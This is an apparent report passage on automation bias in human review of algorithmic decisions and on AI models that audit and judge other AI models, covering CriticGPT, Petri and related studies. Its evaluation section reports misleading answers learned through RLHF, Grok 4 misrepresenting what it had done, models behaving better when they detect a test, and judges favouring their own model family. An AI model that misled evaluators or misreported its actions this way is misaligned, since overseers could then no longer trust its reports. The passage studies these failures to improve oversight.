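The social workers in Colorado and the admissions officers could ignore a score without having to justify it. Many reviewers can't. A simple way to describe their position is that a reviewer rejects a recommendation when

p × b > k,

where p is how likely they think it is to be wrong, b is how much effort they would spend to prevent an error, and k is the extra effort or risk involved in disagreeing.

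Suppose a caseworker is willing to spend up to 20 minutes to prevent a wrong decision. If rejecting a recommendation takes 2 extra minutes, she rejects it whenever she thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If rejecting it takes 10 extra minutes, she does so only when she thinks that chance is above 50%. She will then approve a recommendation that she thinks has a 40% chance of being wrong, even though her judgment hasn't changed and she may not trust the software.

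A rule that makes every correction take longer can create a gap between groups, even though it applies equally to everyone. Suppose that errors about local applicants usually make a reviewer 60% sure that something is wrong, while errors about foreign applicants make her only 40% sure because she finds their documents harder to read. She corrects both kinds of error when a correction takes 2 minutes, but only those about local applicants when it takes 10.

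#### Time: Cigna's claim denials

Time pressure is the most obvious problem, and the American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on Cigna's PxDx system, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one the company accepts for that test or treatment. When the two didn't match, a company doctor could sign the denial in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

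At that speed, doctors need 100 hours to review 300,000 claims. They would need 25,000 hours if they spent five minutes on each. Once a company has planned its staffing around 100 hours, a doctor who stops to read a file immediately falls behind.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't use AI. But a doctor can check little in 1.2 seconds, whether or not the software counts as AI. Cigna also said that the system doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. That distinction is fair, though a patient can still be left with the bill.

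The figure shows that the doctors couldn't have used their medical training or their access to patients' records, both of which the software lacked, so they ratified any errors the system made. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since some claims may have deserved refusal.

Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would determine whether treatment was medically necessary, and the judge accepted at that stage that leaving this decision to an algorithm conflicted with the plans' wording. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna had wrongly denied anyone's claim.

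#### Defaults and accountability: the Home Office's IPIC tool

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a Home Office tool that helps to choose which immigration cases officials deal with, makes accepting its recommendations the easier default. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training manuals for the tool under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials can accept a recommendation by clicking a button, without explaining why, but to reject one they have to write an explanation and tick boxes to give their reasons.

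The Home Office replied that IPIC follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, that it makes the work more efficient, and that a person remains responsible for every decision. All of this can be true while the form still favours agreement. The manuals don't show how many officials accept a recommendation they doubt, and some may write the explanation without hesitation.

Requiring officials to explain their rejections can help the department find faults in the tool, and it can discourage them from overriding recommendations out of prejudice, as some judges in Kentucky may have done. But IPIC's rule creates no similar record of why officials agreed, so when one accepts a bad recommendation because of prejudice or haste, a manager has no written reasons to examine.

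Allegheny County also made disagreement harder by requiring a supervisor's approval to override a "mandatory" label. Staff still overrode it in 34% of cases, so an extra step doesn't always stop reviewers from disagreeing. But the new system probably did influence them, because they screened in 71% of the reports that qualified for the label, up from 58% of those that would have qualified before the tool. The county introduced the tool's advice and the approval rule at the same time, so we can't tell from the data how much of the increase came from each.

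Accountability can make reviewers either more or less willing to overrule an algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less blindly on automation when they had to answer for their decisions. But a hotline worker who overrides a score of 20 knows that her name will be on the decision if the child is later hurt. If she follows the score and investigates a harmless family, she can point to the tool, and the family may never learn why she came. She therefore has more reason to fear wrongly overriding a high score than wrongly following it, whatever the evidence in the case.

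## AI systems that gather the evidence for judging other AI systems

AI developers use the same two stages to judge their own products. Before releasing a language model, a company wants to know whether the model answers correctly, flatters its users or helps people commit crimes. Its staff decide what to do about the results, but other language models often collect and select the evidence the staff see. Those models may have been trained on similar data and by similar methods to the model they examine, so both may get the same things wrong, a risk that courts and child protection offices don't usually face.

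Developers accept that risk because there is too much for people to read. *Petri* (2025) describes an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The tool's first demonstration covered 14 models, with 555 test conversations for each, or 7,770 in total. Transcripts of such conversations often run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each transcript took an hour to read, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to read them all. Even a single answer can take a long time to check, especially if it contains code.

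Models help people judge other AI systems in two main ways. In the first, a model criticises an answer, and a person who can see the critique grades the answer. In the second, an automated auditor runs tests, scores the transcripts and passes a selection of them to a person.

### A critique beside the answer

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, reports an early test of the first arrangement. People looked for flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some people also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately hidden. People found it 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them.

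The help didn't save time, and people who had it still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. They made more valid criticisms of the misleading summaries than people without help (0.96 per summary compared with 0.62), but also more invalid ones (about 0.39 compared with about 0.23). The share of criticisms that were valid stayed about the same, at 71% with help and 73% without.

Most of the model's critiques were about something the summary had left out. The model could find these omissions because it had the whole text, unlike the automatic checks at the DBS.

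Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model reports every flaw it can recognise. Their model could give a yes-or-no judgment on whether an answer had a flaw, and could separately write a critique. They had it write two answers to the same question, then chose the better one in two ways. One used the model's yes-or-no judgments, and the other used people's ratings of how serious each criticism in its critiques was. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about quality that its critiques don't convey.

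Choosing answers by the model's yes-or-no judgments worked better than choosing by its critiques for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The gap for summaries was about the same in small and large models, so there was no sign that larger models would close it. A model can recognise a poor answer without knowing what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to have flaws. Someone who sees only the critique doesn't get that hint, so it may help to show the yes-or-no judgment as well.

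### Critics that find more bugs and invent some

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. The researchers then trained a critic, CriticGPT, largely on contractors' ratings of critiques of this code. Because the raters knew about the inserted bugs, they knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

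CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. When the code contained errors ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would help human graders most.

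Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique reviewed ChatGPT's own errors about as thoroughly as CriticGPT did, with fewer invented bugs, and much more thoroughly than people working without it. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they were better at removing its false alarms than at finding what it had missed. A benefits official is in much the same position when they can clear a flagged claim but never see an unflagged one.

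Critiques can also help identify which answers to recheck. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of these cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of a "flawless" answer that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much reading the critiques helped reviewers, because CriticGPT had chosen which answers they would recheck. Choosing those answers well is useful in itself, though some raters may also have believed problems that CriticGPT invented.

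### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Human grades affect more than the answers being graded because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people overlook a certain kind of error, this training can reward it.

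*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both times.

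| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading: predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The reading model's arguments became more consistent, and its invented evidence became more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the few tests people thought to run. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was what the training rewarded.

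Readers had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to read. They therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, as a caseworker with a 50-page transcript may rely on the summary. More time might have reduced the effect. The result for programs is less direct evidence about human feedback, because the researchers used the two simple tests to imitate how people check code.

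A critic model such as CriticGPT can also learn to write critiques that are convincing but wrong, because its training rewarded critiques that people rated highly. Inserting known bugs into the code offers some protection, since a rater can tell when a fluent critique has missed one. It helps less when the critique makes an obscure false claim about another part of the code, which the rater may not be able to refute.

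### How Petri builds a case about a model

The second arrangement automates more of the work. Petri uses three models: the target under test, an auditor that talks to it, and a judge that scores the conversation. A person provides a seed instruction, which describes a scenario in ordinary language. In one seed, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them through a drip. The auditor invents the details, writes the patient's messages and adapts to the target's replies. In other scenarios it also simulates software tools and their output. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

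People still choose most of what Petri tests for. Anthropic found that models were good at varying a seed scenario but poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. The first release had 111 seeds, covering behaviour such as deception and excessive agreement with users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, including one type in which the target model receives private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.

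The judge extracts quotations from the transcript before writing its assessment, and quoting first reduced the number of details it made up. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists 38 things that the judge can score from 1 to 10, such as whether the target flattered the user without prompting. The judge gives a written reason for each score and cites particular messages. The most worrying transcripts then go to a person, according to Anthropic's announcement of the first release. That person's case file consists of the scores, the reasons and the selected transcripts, all drawn from the full set of conversations.

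### Whether the judge reads transcripts as people would

Anthropic's account of the first release gives figures for agreement between judges but none for agreement between a judge and human readers, so users have to work out for themselves how far to trust the scores. Anthropic recommends that they check the judge against a small set of transcripts they have read themselves, and warns that the judge may miss subtle problems and flag harmless behaviour.

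When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two rankings typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. Anthropic sees an advantage in some variation between runs during exploratory work, because a judge that always gave a transcript the same score could underrate the same group of transcripts every time.

In the demonstration, each of five models served as both auditor and judge, giving 25 combinations for every seed. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) as less misaligned, or roughly less prone to unwanted behaviour, than the other judges did. Its scores for other companies' models were closer to the other judges' scores. Anthropic calls this slight evidence that judges favour models from their own family. It could also mean that GPT-5 understood the OpenAI models' replies better than the other judges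 did, and only careful human readings could settle which explanation is right. Averaging the five judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's bias, but it can't remove an error they all make.

### What a shared blind spot hides

Suppose a company tests a model that helps caseworkers check asylum interviews. An Ethiopian claimant gives a date in the Ethiopian calendar, which runs seven to eight years behind the Western one, and the model reports a contradiction. An AI auditor that also missed the calendar difference would accept this, and an AI judge that missed it would score the answer as helpful, so no one would read the transcript.

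In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a serious fault. The judge flags 100 transcripts, 40 of which contain a fault, and misses the other 10 faulty ones. A person has time to read 40 transcripts. They will find about two faults if they pick at random from the full set, and about 16 if they pick at random from the flagged ones. This eightfold increase is a strong argument for using a judge.

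But suppose all 10 missed faults involve dates. Even someone who reads every flagged transcript will find 40 faults, none of them involving dates. They may conclude that the model handles dates well, although the flagged transcripts would give that impression whether or not the model did.

A second judge helps only if it misses different things. If each judge misses a share m of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

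P(both miss a fault) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at 20%, the number of faults that both judges miss depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between the judges' misses | Faults both miss, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 |

Agreement between judges doesn't reveal ρ, because they also agree when both are right. The two Claude judges had the highest correlation of any pair in Anthropic's test, but this could be because they made the same errors or because both judged well. To find out which, someone has to plant known faults or read transcripts that both judges passed. People can also supply knowledge the models lack at the start, for example by writing a seed about the Ethiopian calendar that includes the correct answer.

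The auditor can introduce its own bias before anything reaches the judge. Petri's simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as people in a large collection of real chats, and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Its audits might therefore rarely trigger a fault that appears mainly when users write curtly or in imperfect English.

### Low scores that have another explanation

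A model can also get a low score for bad behaviour because of how the test is designed. In the second version of Petri, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, partly by placing opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and among more ordinary material. Several models then took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some models had probably not noticed the opportunities.

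The score combines two quantities:

observed rate = share of tests where the model notices the opportunity × share of those where it takes it.

If a model detects 80% of its opportunities to misbehave and acts on a quarter of those, the observed rate of misbehavior is 20%. If it detects only 40%, the rate falls to 10%, although it still acts on a quarter of the opportunities it detects. The score alone would look like an improvement, so reading the low-scoring transcripts is the only way to find this out.

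The researchers had a good reason to make the change, since models can sometimes tell they are being tested and may then behave better than in real use. Later work by Anthropic measures realism by pairing an audit transcript with one from real use and asking a model which is real. In one set of coding scenarios, the model mistook the audit for real use 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart. The measurement depends on a model's judgment, so people might find the same transcripts more or less realistic.

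### What people found with the tool's help

The correction to the misleading scores is also evidence in favour of Petri, since the researchers could see what had happened by reading its transcripts. They also used transcripts to find a pattern behind the unusually high score that xAI's Grok 4 received for deceiving users. In them, the model often acted without being asked and then misrepresented what it had done.

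People can also use controlled experiments to test what they notice in the transcripts. After reading conversations in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported apparent wrongdoing by a simulated company, Anthropic varied the scenarios and tested several models. Some models still tried to report a company for secretly dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the files explicitly described the dumping as harmless. This suggests that the models were partly responding to the way the story was told, which a "whistleblowing" score alone wouldn't have shown.

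The tool also makes such tests quick to build. Anthropic used it to rebuild in about 15 minutes an evaluation that had taken more than an afternoon. Researchers who can run many tests are more likely to find a fault that nobody suspected, and they can spend the time they save on reading.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls it. This reduces the risk that a company will adjust the test to suit its own products. But users can still choose an auditor and a judge from the same model family as the target, so the models' errors may not be independent.

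### When a company's models rate its own progress

A similar dependence could arise when a company measures how much its models speed up its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this speedup and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Employee surveys are one source of such evidence, but they can be unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

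Suppose a company instead had one of its own models estimate, each month, what share of the research its models had led. The rater could give related models too much credit, as GPT-5 may have done, or too little. If the same model did every rating and always overstated the share by the same proportion, the measured growth rate would be correct even though each monthly estimate was too high. If a newer model replaced it partway through, some of the measured growth could come from the change of rater.

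The company could test for both problems by having outside researchers rate a sample of each month's work without seeing the model's ratings. It could then publish how often the two sets of ratings agree and which way they differ.

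## Review procedures that keep the person's judgment independent

Outside researchers who rate a company's work without seeing its model's ratings form their own opinions, so they can disagree with the model. Police forces, hospitals and benefits offices can protect their reviewers' judgment in similar ways, using procedures that each address a particular fault.

| Procedure | Fault it can repair | Fault it leaves |
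|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | A score pulls the reviewer's judgment towards it | Mistakes the reviewer and the algorithm share |
| Sequential unmasking | Knowing the suspect changes how an examiner reads a mark | Marks too poor to compare |
| Hiding scores, shuffling lists | The examiner relies on a score or a position | A close lookalike anywhere on the list |
| Blind lineup | The officer steers the witness | A suspect chosen for his resemblance to the culprit |
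| Reading the source before the summary | The summary leaves something out | Facts nobody recorded |
| A second file from the opposing side | The first file is one-sided | Facts that both files omit |
| Random review of unflagged cases | The algorithm passes over cases | Wrong decisions on flagged cases |
| Planted errors | Nobody knows how many errors reviewers catch | The errors themselves, until someone acts on the results |

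### Deciding before the advice appears

If an officer writes down an estimate before seeing the algorithm's, the algorithm hasn't influenced that estimate. Agudo and colleagues tested this order in two online experiments about criminal guilt.

In the first study, 150 Spanish participants read three cases with seven witness statements each. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants gave their own judgment (high, medium or low), then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. The others did the two steps in the opposite order.

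| Participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer after confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgment in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

People who judged first did much better than the other group until they saw the AI's wrong rating. After that, their lead was no longer statistically significant. Of the 49 who had judged correctly, at least 17 abandoned the right answer. Few of them switched to the AI's answer. Only 10 of the 74 people in the group ended up agreeing with it, while 32 chose "medium".

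In the second experiment, 260 participants rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 for those who saw the AI's rating first. When the witnesses suggested guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 for those who judged first and 71 for those who saw the AI's rating first. But once both groups had seen the AI's ratings, only about 30% of each were right in all three cases where the AI was misleading, although the researchers had chosen testimony with an obvious answer. Seeing correct advice first made no significant difference this time, so the benefit in the last row of the table may not be reliable.

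Deciding first therefore helps most if the first decision still counts afterwards. The software could lock the officer's initial 16 and send the case to a colleague whenever the officer and the algorithm disagree. Agudo and colleagues recommend such a third party. The colleague should see the boy and his records before seeing either number. This requires one extra review for each disagreement, and it doesn't catch errors when the officer and the algorithm make the same mistake.

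A locked first answer also gives the agency a good measure of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes measuring it by how often people give up a correct first judgment after seeing a wrong output. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, that rate was at least 35%.

Delaying the AI's advice helps less when the advice is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a customised GPT-4's opinion on difficult cases either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary references. The three-point difference could be chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large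 Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI included the right answer in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% without it, and the AI rarely led them to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. Neither trial deliberately biased the AI, so they are better evidence about the value of good advice than about protection from bad advice.

In the study by Everett and colleagues, doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering those answers, but they noticed that its analysis still seemed to follow the doctors' answers. An agency that wants an independent second opinion from software should therefore hide the person's answer from it.

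### Interfaces that make people think

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick judgment, such as a delay or a request for the user's own answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions, offered suggestions with explanations. Some people saw these immediately. With the three forcing designs, people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

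| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs were more than three times as likely to be right as people who saw its suggestion immediately, but they still did much worse than people without AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Overall accuracy barely changed because people also made less use of good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with a forcing design.

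That trade-off can still make decisions fairer. Suppose that reviewers have the same success rates as these participants, and that an algorithm is right about 90% of people in one group and 60% in another. If reviewers see its advice immediately, they will be right about 66% of the first group and 46% of the second. With a forcing design, they will be right about 63% and 51%. The gap falls from 19 percentage points to 12, though decisions about the first group become slightly less accurate.

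The benefit may not carry over to other work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Asking users which design they prefer won't identify the safest one. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more and liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

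### Explanations from the same software

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explaining an algorithm's output helps reviewers find its errors. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others.

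| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (the table's figures are rounded), which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a further loss of 2.7 points and a gain of 7.2. The explanations may have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't restore clinicians' unaided accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, which was also not a significant gain.

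An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the algorithm's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A citation to an exact page and line lets a caseworker check a claim in seconds, though it can't show what the algorithm left out.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

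Adding a warning to a review procedure takes almost no effort. In an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023, *Check the box!*) told some participants that the system could make errors, told others that they were responsible for the decision, and gave the rest only general information. They also varied how far the dashboard condensed the applicants' data.

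Participants who learned about possible errors checked the information more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility had no such effect. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and conscientious people may do both. Participants with highly condensed data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that displayed it. Kupfer and colleagues recommend condensing the data less, which makes sense, although spending more time on the data may not improve the decision.

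In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to classify images of fictitious tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI gave them recommendations, which were always wrong for one kind of sample. In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of those samples. The error rate was 20% for people who read that 80% were correct, and 29% for people who had no accuracy figure. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

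A general warning that AI can be biased reduced errors in the second experiment, but hardly changed them in the third while people were using the AI:

| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong, third experiment | AI with warning | AI without warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the AI was on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| After the AI was switched off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people kept after using the AI. They infer this because the warned group didn't differ significantly from people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups also didn't differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment supports this conclusion only weakly.

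Most of these participants were not experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Experienced reviewers may therefore need less protection than the online experiments suggest. It would be risky to rely on this, because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study lost 11 points of accuracy on a familiar kind of diagnosis.

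### Controlling the order of evidence in forensic work

Those experiments measured the effects of using a procedure. Forensic scientists also recommend some procedures mainly on principle, including linear sequential unmasking, which controls when an examiner learns each piece of information. For a fingerprint, it could work as follows.

1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene alone and records its features.
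2. The examiner then receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. A colleague releases any other relevant information, starting with the most objective and least suggestive.
4. The examiner records each change of opinion and the reason for it.

The forensic examiner never sees irrelevant information, such as the suspect's confession. The laboratory has to pay someone to hold back the rest and release it later.

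The order prevents a kind of circular reasoning, in which an examiner sees a detail in the suspect's print and then "finds" it in a smudged mark. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI moved towards this approach partly because investigators found circular reasoning in its mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of evidence. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. An examiner using a face search could record the visible features of the probe image before opening the candidate list.

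*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review of 29 studies that found confirmation bias in 14 forensic disciplines. This is good evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show how much keeping the person's judgment independent improves accuracy.

Some examiners object that knowing more about a case makes their decisions more accurate, since a confession, for example, is evidence of guilt. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who used a mathematical model to show that irrelevant information can lower an examiner's threshold for declaring a match and markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The court can also hear about the confession separately, so if it influences the fingerprint report as well, the jury counts it twice.

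### Hidden scores, shuffled lists and blind lineups

A police force can apply the same principle to a candidate list by removing biographical details, hiding the similarity scores and shuffling the order. The evidence is strongest for removing criminal records. Stewart and Kukucka found that randomly assigned criminal histories changed which face people chose, whereas random scores changed only how similar the faces looked. Shuffling may help because fingerprint examiners appear to make more false identifications near the top of a list.

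Shuffling the candidates slows examiners down if they normally stop at the first match. The software might have put the true match first, but in a random order it is on average about tenth on a list of 20. Shuffling adds no time if examiners have to compare every candidate anyway. Hiding a score discards information, since a high score can be real evidence of a match. The force can avoid this by revealing the score after the examiner has recorded a decision.

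Changing the form of the advice is a milder option. The MIT EECS news article *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes an experiment in which participants decided how to respond to emergency calls. Advice from a biased AI strongly influenced them when it was phrased as an instruction to call the police or seek medical help, but they kept to their original, unbiased decisions when it only flagged a risk of violence.

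In a blind lineup, the officer who shows the photographs doesn't know which one shows the suspect, so the officer can't steer the witness, even unintentionally, by pausing at the suspect's photograph or asking for a second look at it. A small force without a spare officer can put the photographs in identical folders and shuffle them, so that only the witness sees which photograph is in the open folder.

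Blind lineups are a standard recommendation in eyewitness research, but blinding can't fix a lineup whose suspect merely looks like the culprit, since the witness may pick him for his face without any hint from the officer.

### Reading the source first, and a second file

A caseworker who reads the transcript before the summary can write down the basis of the claim and its main supporting facts, then compare her notes with the summary. She may find a date she missed, and she may notice that the summary omits the soldiers coming to the boy's school. The shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues offers some indirect support for reading in this order, because summaries influenced people less when they read the reviews first.

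When the source material is too long for the reviewer to read, an agency can commission a second file from someone who hasn't seen the first. That person searches the source material for evidence against the first file's conclusion. In a barring case, for example, one file would contain the evidence of harm and the other the evidence in the worker's favour. The reviewer reads both, in an order that varies from case to case.

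The argument for a second file rests mostly on principle, with some indirect evidence. In Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment on merging schools, about a third of the people who received the other side's arguments changed their recommendation. In OpenAI's test of critiques, people who saw them found more hidden flaws but also made more invalid criticisms. A preparer whose job is to find opposing evidence will usually find something, so a weak opposing case may look stronger than it is. If the same language model writes both files, it may overlook the same page in both.

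### Random review of unflagged cases

None of these procedures helps someone whose case never reaches a reviewer. To find missed cases, an agency has to review a random sample of the cases the algorithm didn't flag.

Suppose the algorithm leaves 100,000 claims unflagged and 2% of them contain an error it should have caught. The chance that a random sample of 150 contains at least one such claim is

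1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95.

The agency should expect to find about three missed claims in the sample. One is enough to prove that the algorithm misses cases, but even three are too few for a precise estimate, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%, or 400 to 5,700 missed claims. If the sample contains none, the agency can't rule out a problem, because this would happen about one time in twenty even with 2,000 missed claims.

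Comparing two groups requires a much larger sample. Suppose the algorithm misses errors in 1% of one group's unflagged claims and 3% of the other's, and the agency samples 75 claims from each. On average, it would find 0.75 missed errors in the first group's sample and 2.25 in the second's. In about 28% of such comparisons, the first group's sample would contain at least as many missed errors as the second's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the agency would need about 770 claims from each group, roughly ten times the original sample.

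These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error, which requires a full investigation of each sampled claim. If the investigation involves asking people for documents, about 147 of the 150 claimants will be asked for them although nothing is wrong with their claims. The agency can reduce that burden by starting with records it already holds. It should also mix the random cases with flagged ones so that reviewers can't tell them apart, as DWP does with requests for benefit advances.

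### Planted errors

An agency can also test its reviewers by planting errors. It takes a closed case whose correct outcome is well established, removes an important fact from the summary and puts the case in a reviewer's queue. It records whether the reviewer finds the fact in the source material, then withdraws the case before anyone acts on the decision.

Researchers already plant wrong advice in experiments. In *World of ScoreCraft*, an experiment on classifying sleep stages, they made 20% of the recommendations deliberately wrong, basing them on common misclassifications so that they would look realistic. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) identified aircraft as friendly or enemy, then received advice that was correct or incorrect at random. Including correct advice matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

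If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted omissions, their estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The agency should compare catch rates across groups of claimants. It should also keep planted errors rare, since reviewers who expect an error in one of every five files will probably read more carefully than usual.

Repeating the test may reveal a decline in officials' ability to catch errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that his own research linked systems that give direct answers to growing reliance over time, and that people then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after repeated use. Agencies would have to tell staff about these tests, and punishing individuals for their results may teach them to reject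 good advice from the system.

### The objection that independence takes back the time saved

Agencies often buy these tools to save time, and an independent review can use up that time. How much time it adds depends on what the reviewer would have to do anyway. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who decided first took 688 seconds per case, and those who saw the AI first took 631. The 57-second difference could be chance, but it was 92 seconds and statistically significant when the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. All the doctors worked from a short case description, so deciding first added little reading.

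Summaries save time mostly because caseworkers read less. In the Home Office's pilot, a summary saved 23 minutes per transcript, but a caseworker who first reads the transcript as thoroughly as before saves none of that time. The agency might instead have a second caseworker read the transcript in full before every refusal. At about 72 minutes each, those readings would take more time than the summaries save once refusals made up more than 32% of decisions.

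A quicker arrangement is to have caseworkers decide a random tenth of cases without the summary. This adds an average of 2.3 minutes per case and keeps 90% of the time saving. It doesn't directly protect claimants in the other nine-tenths, but the agency can compare the two sets of decisions to learn whether the summaries change outcomes, and for whom. It can then use full readings where they matter most.

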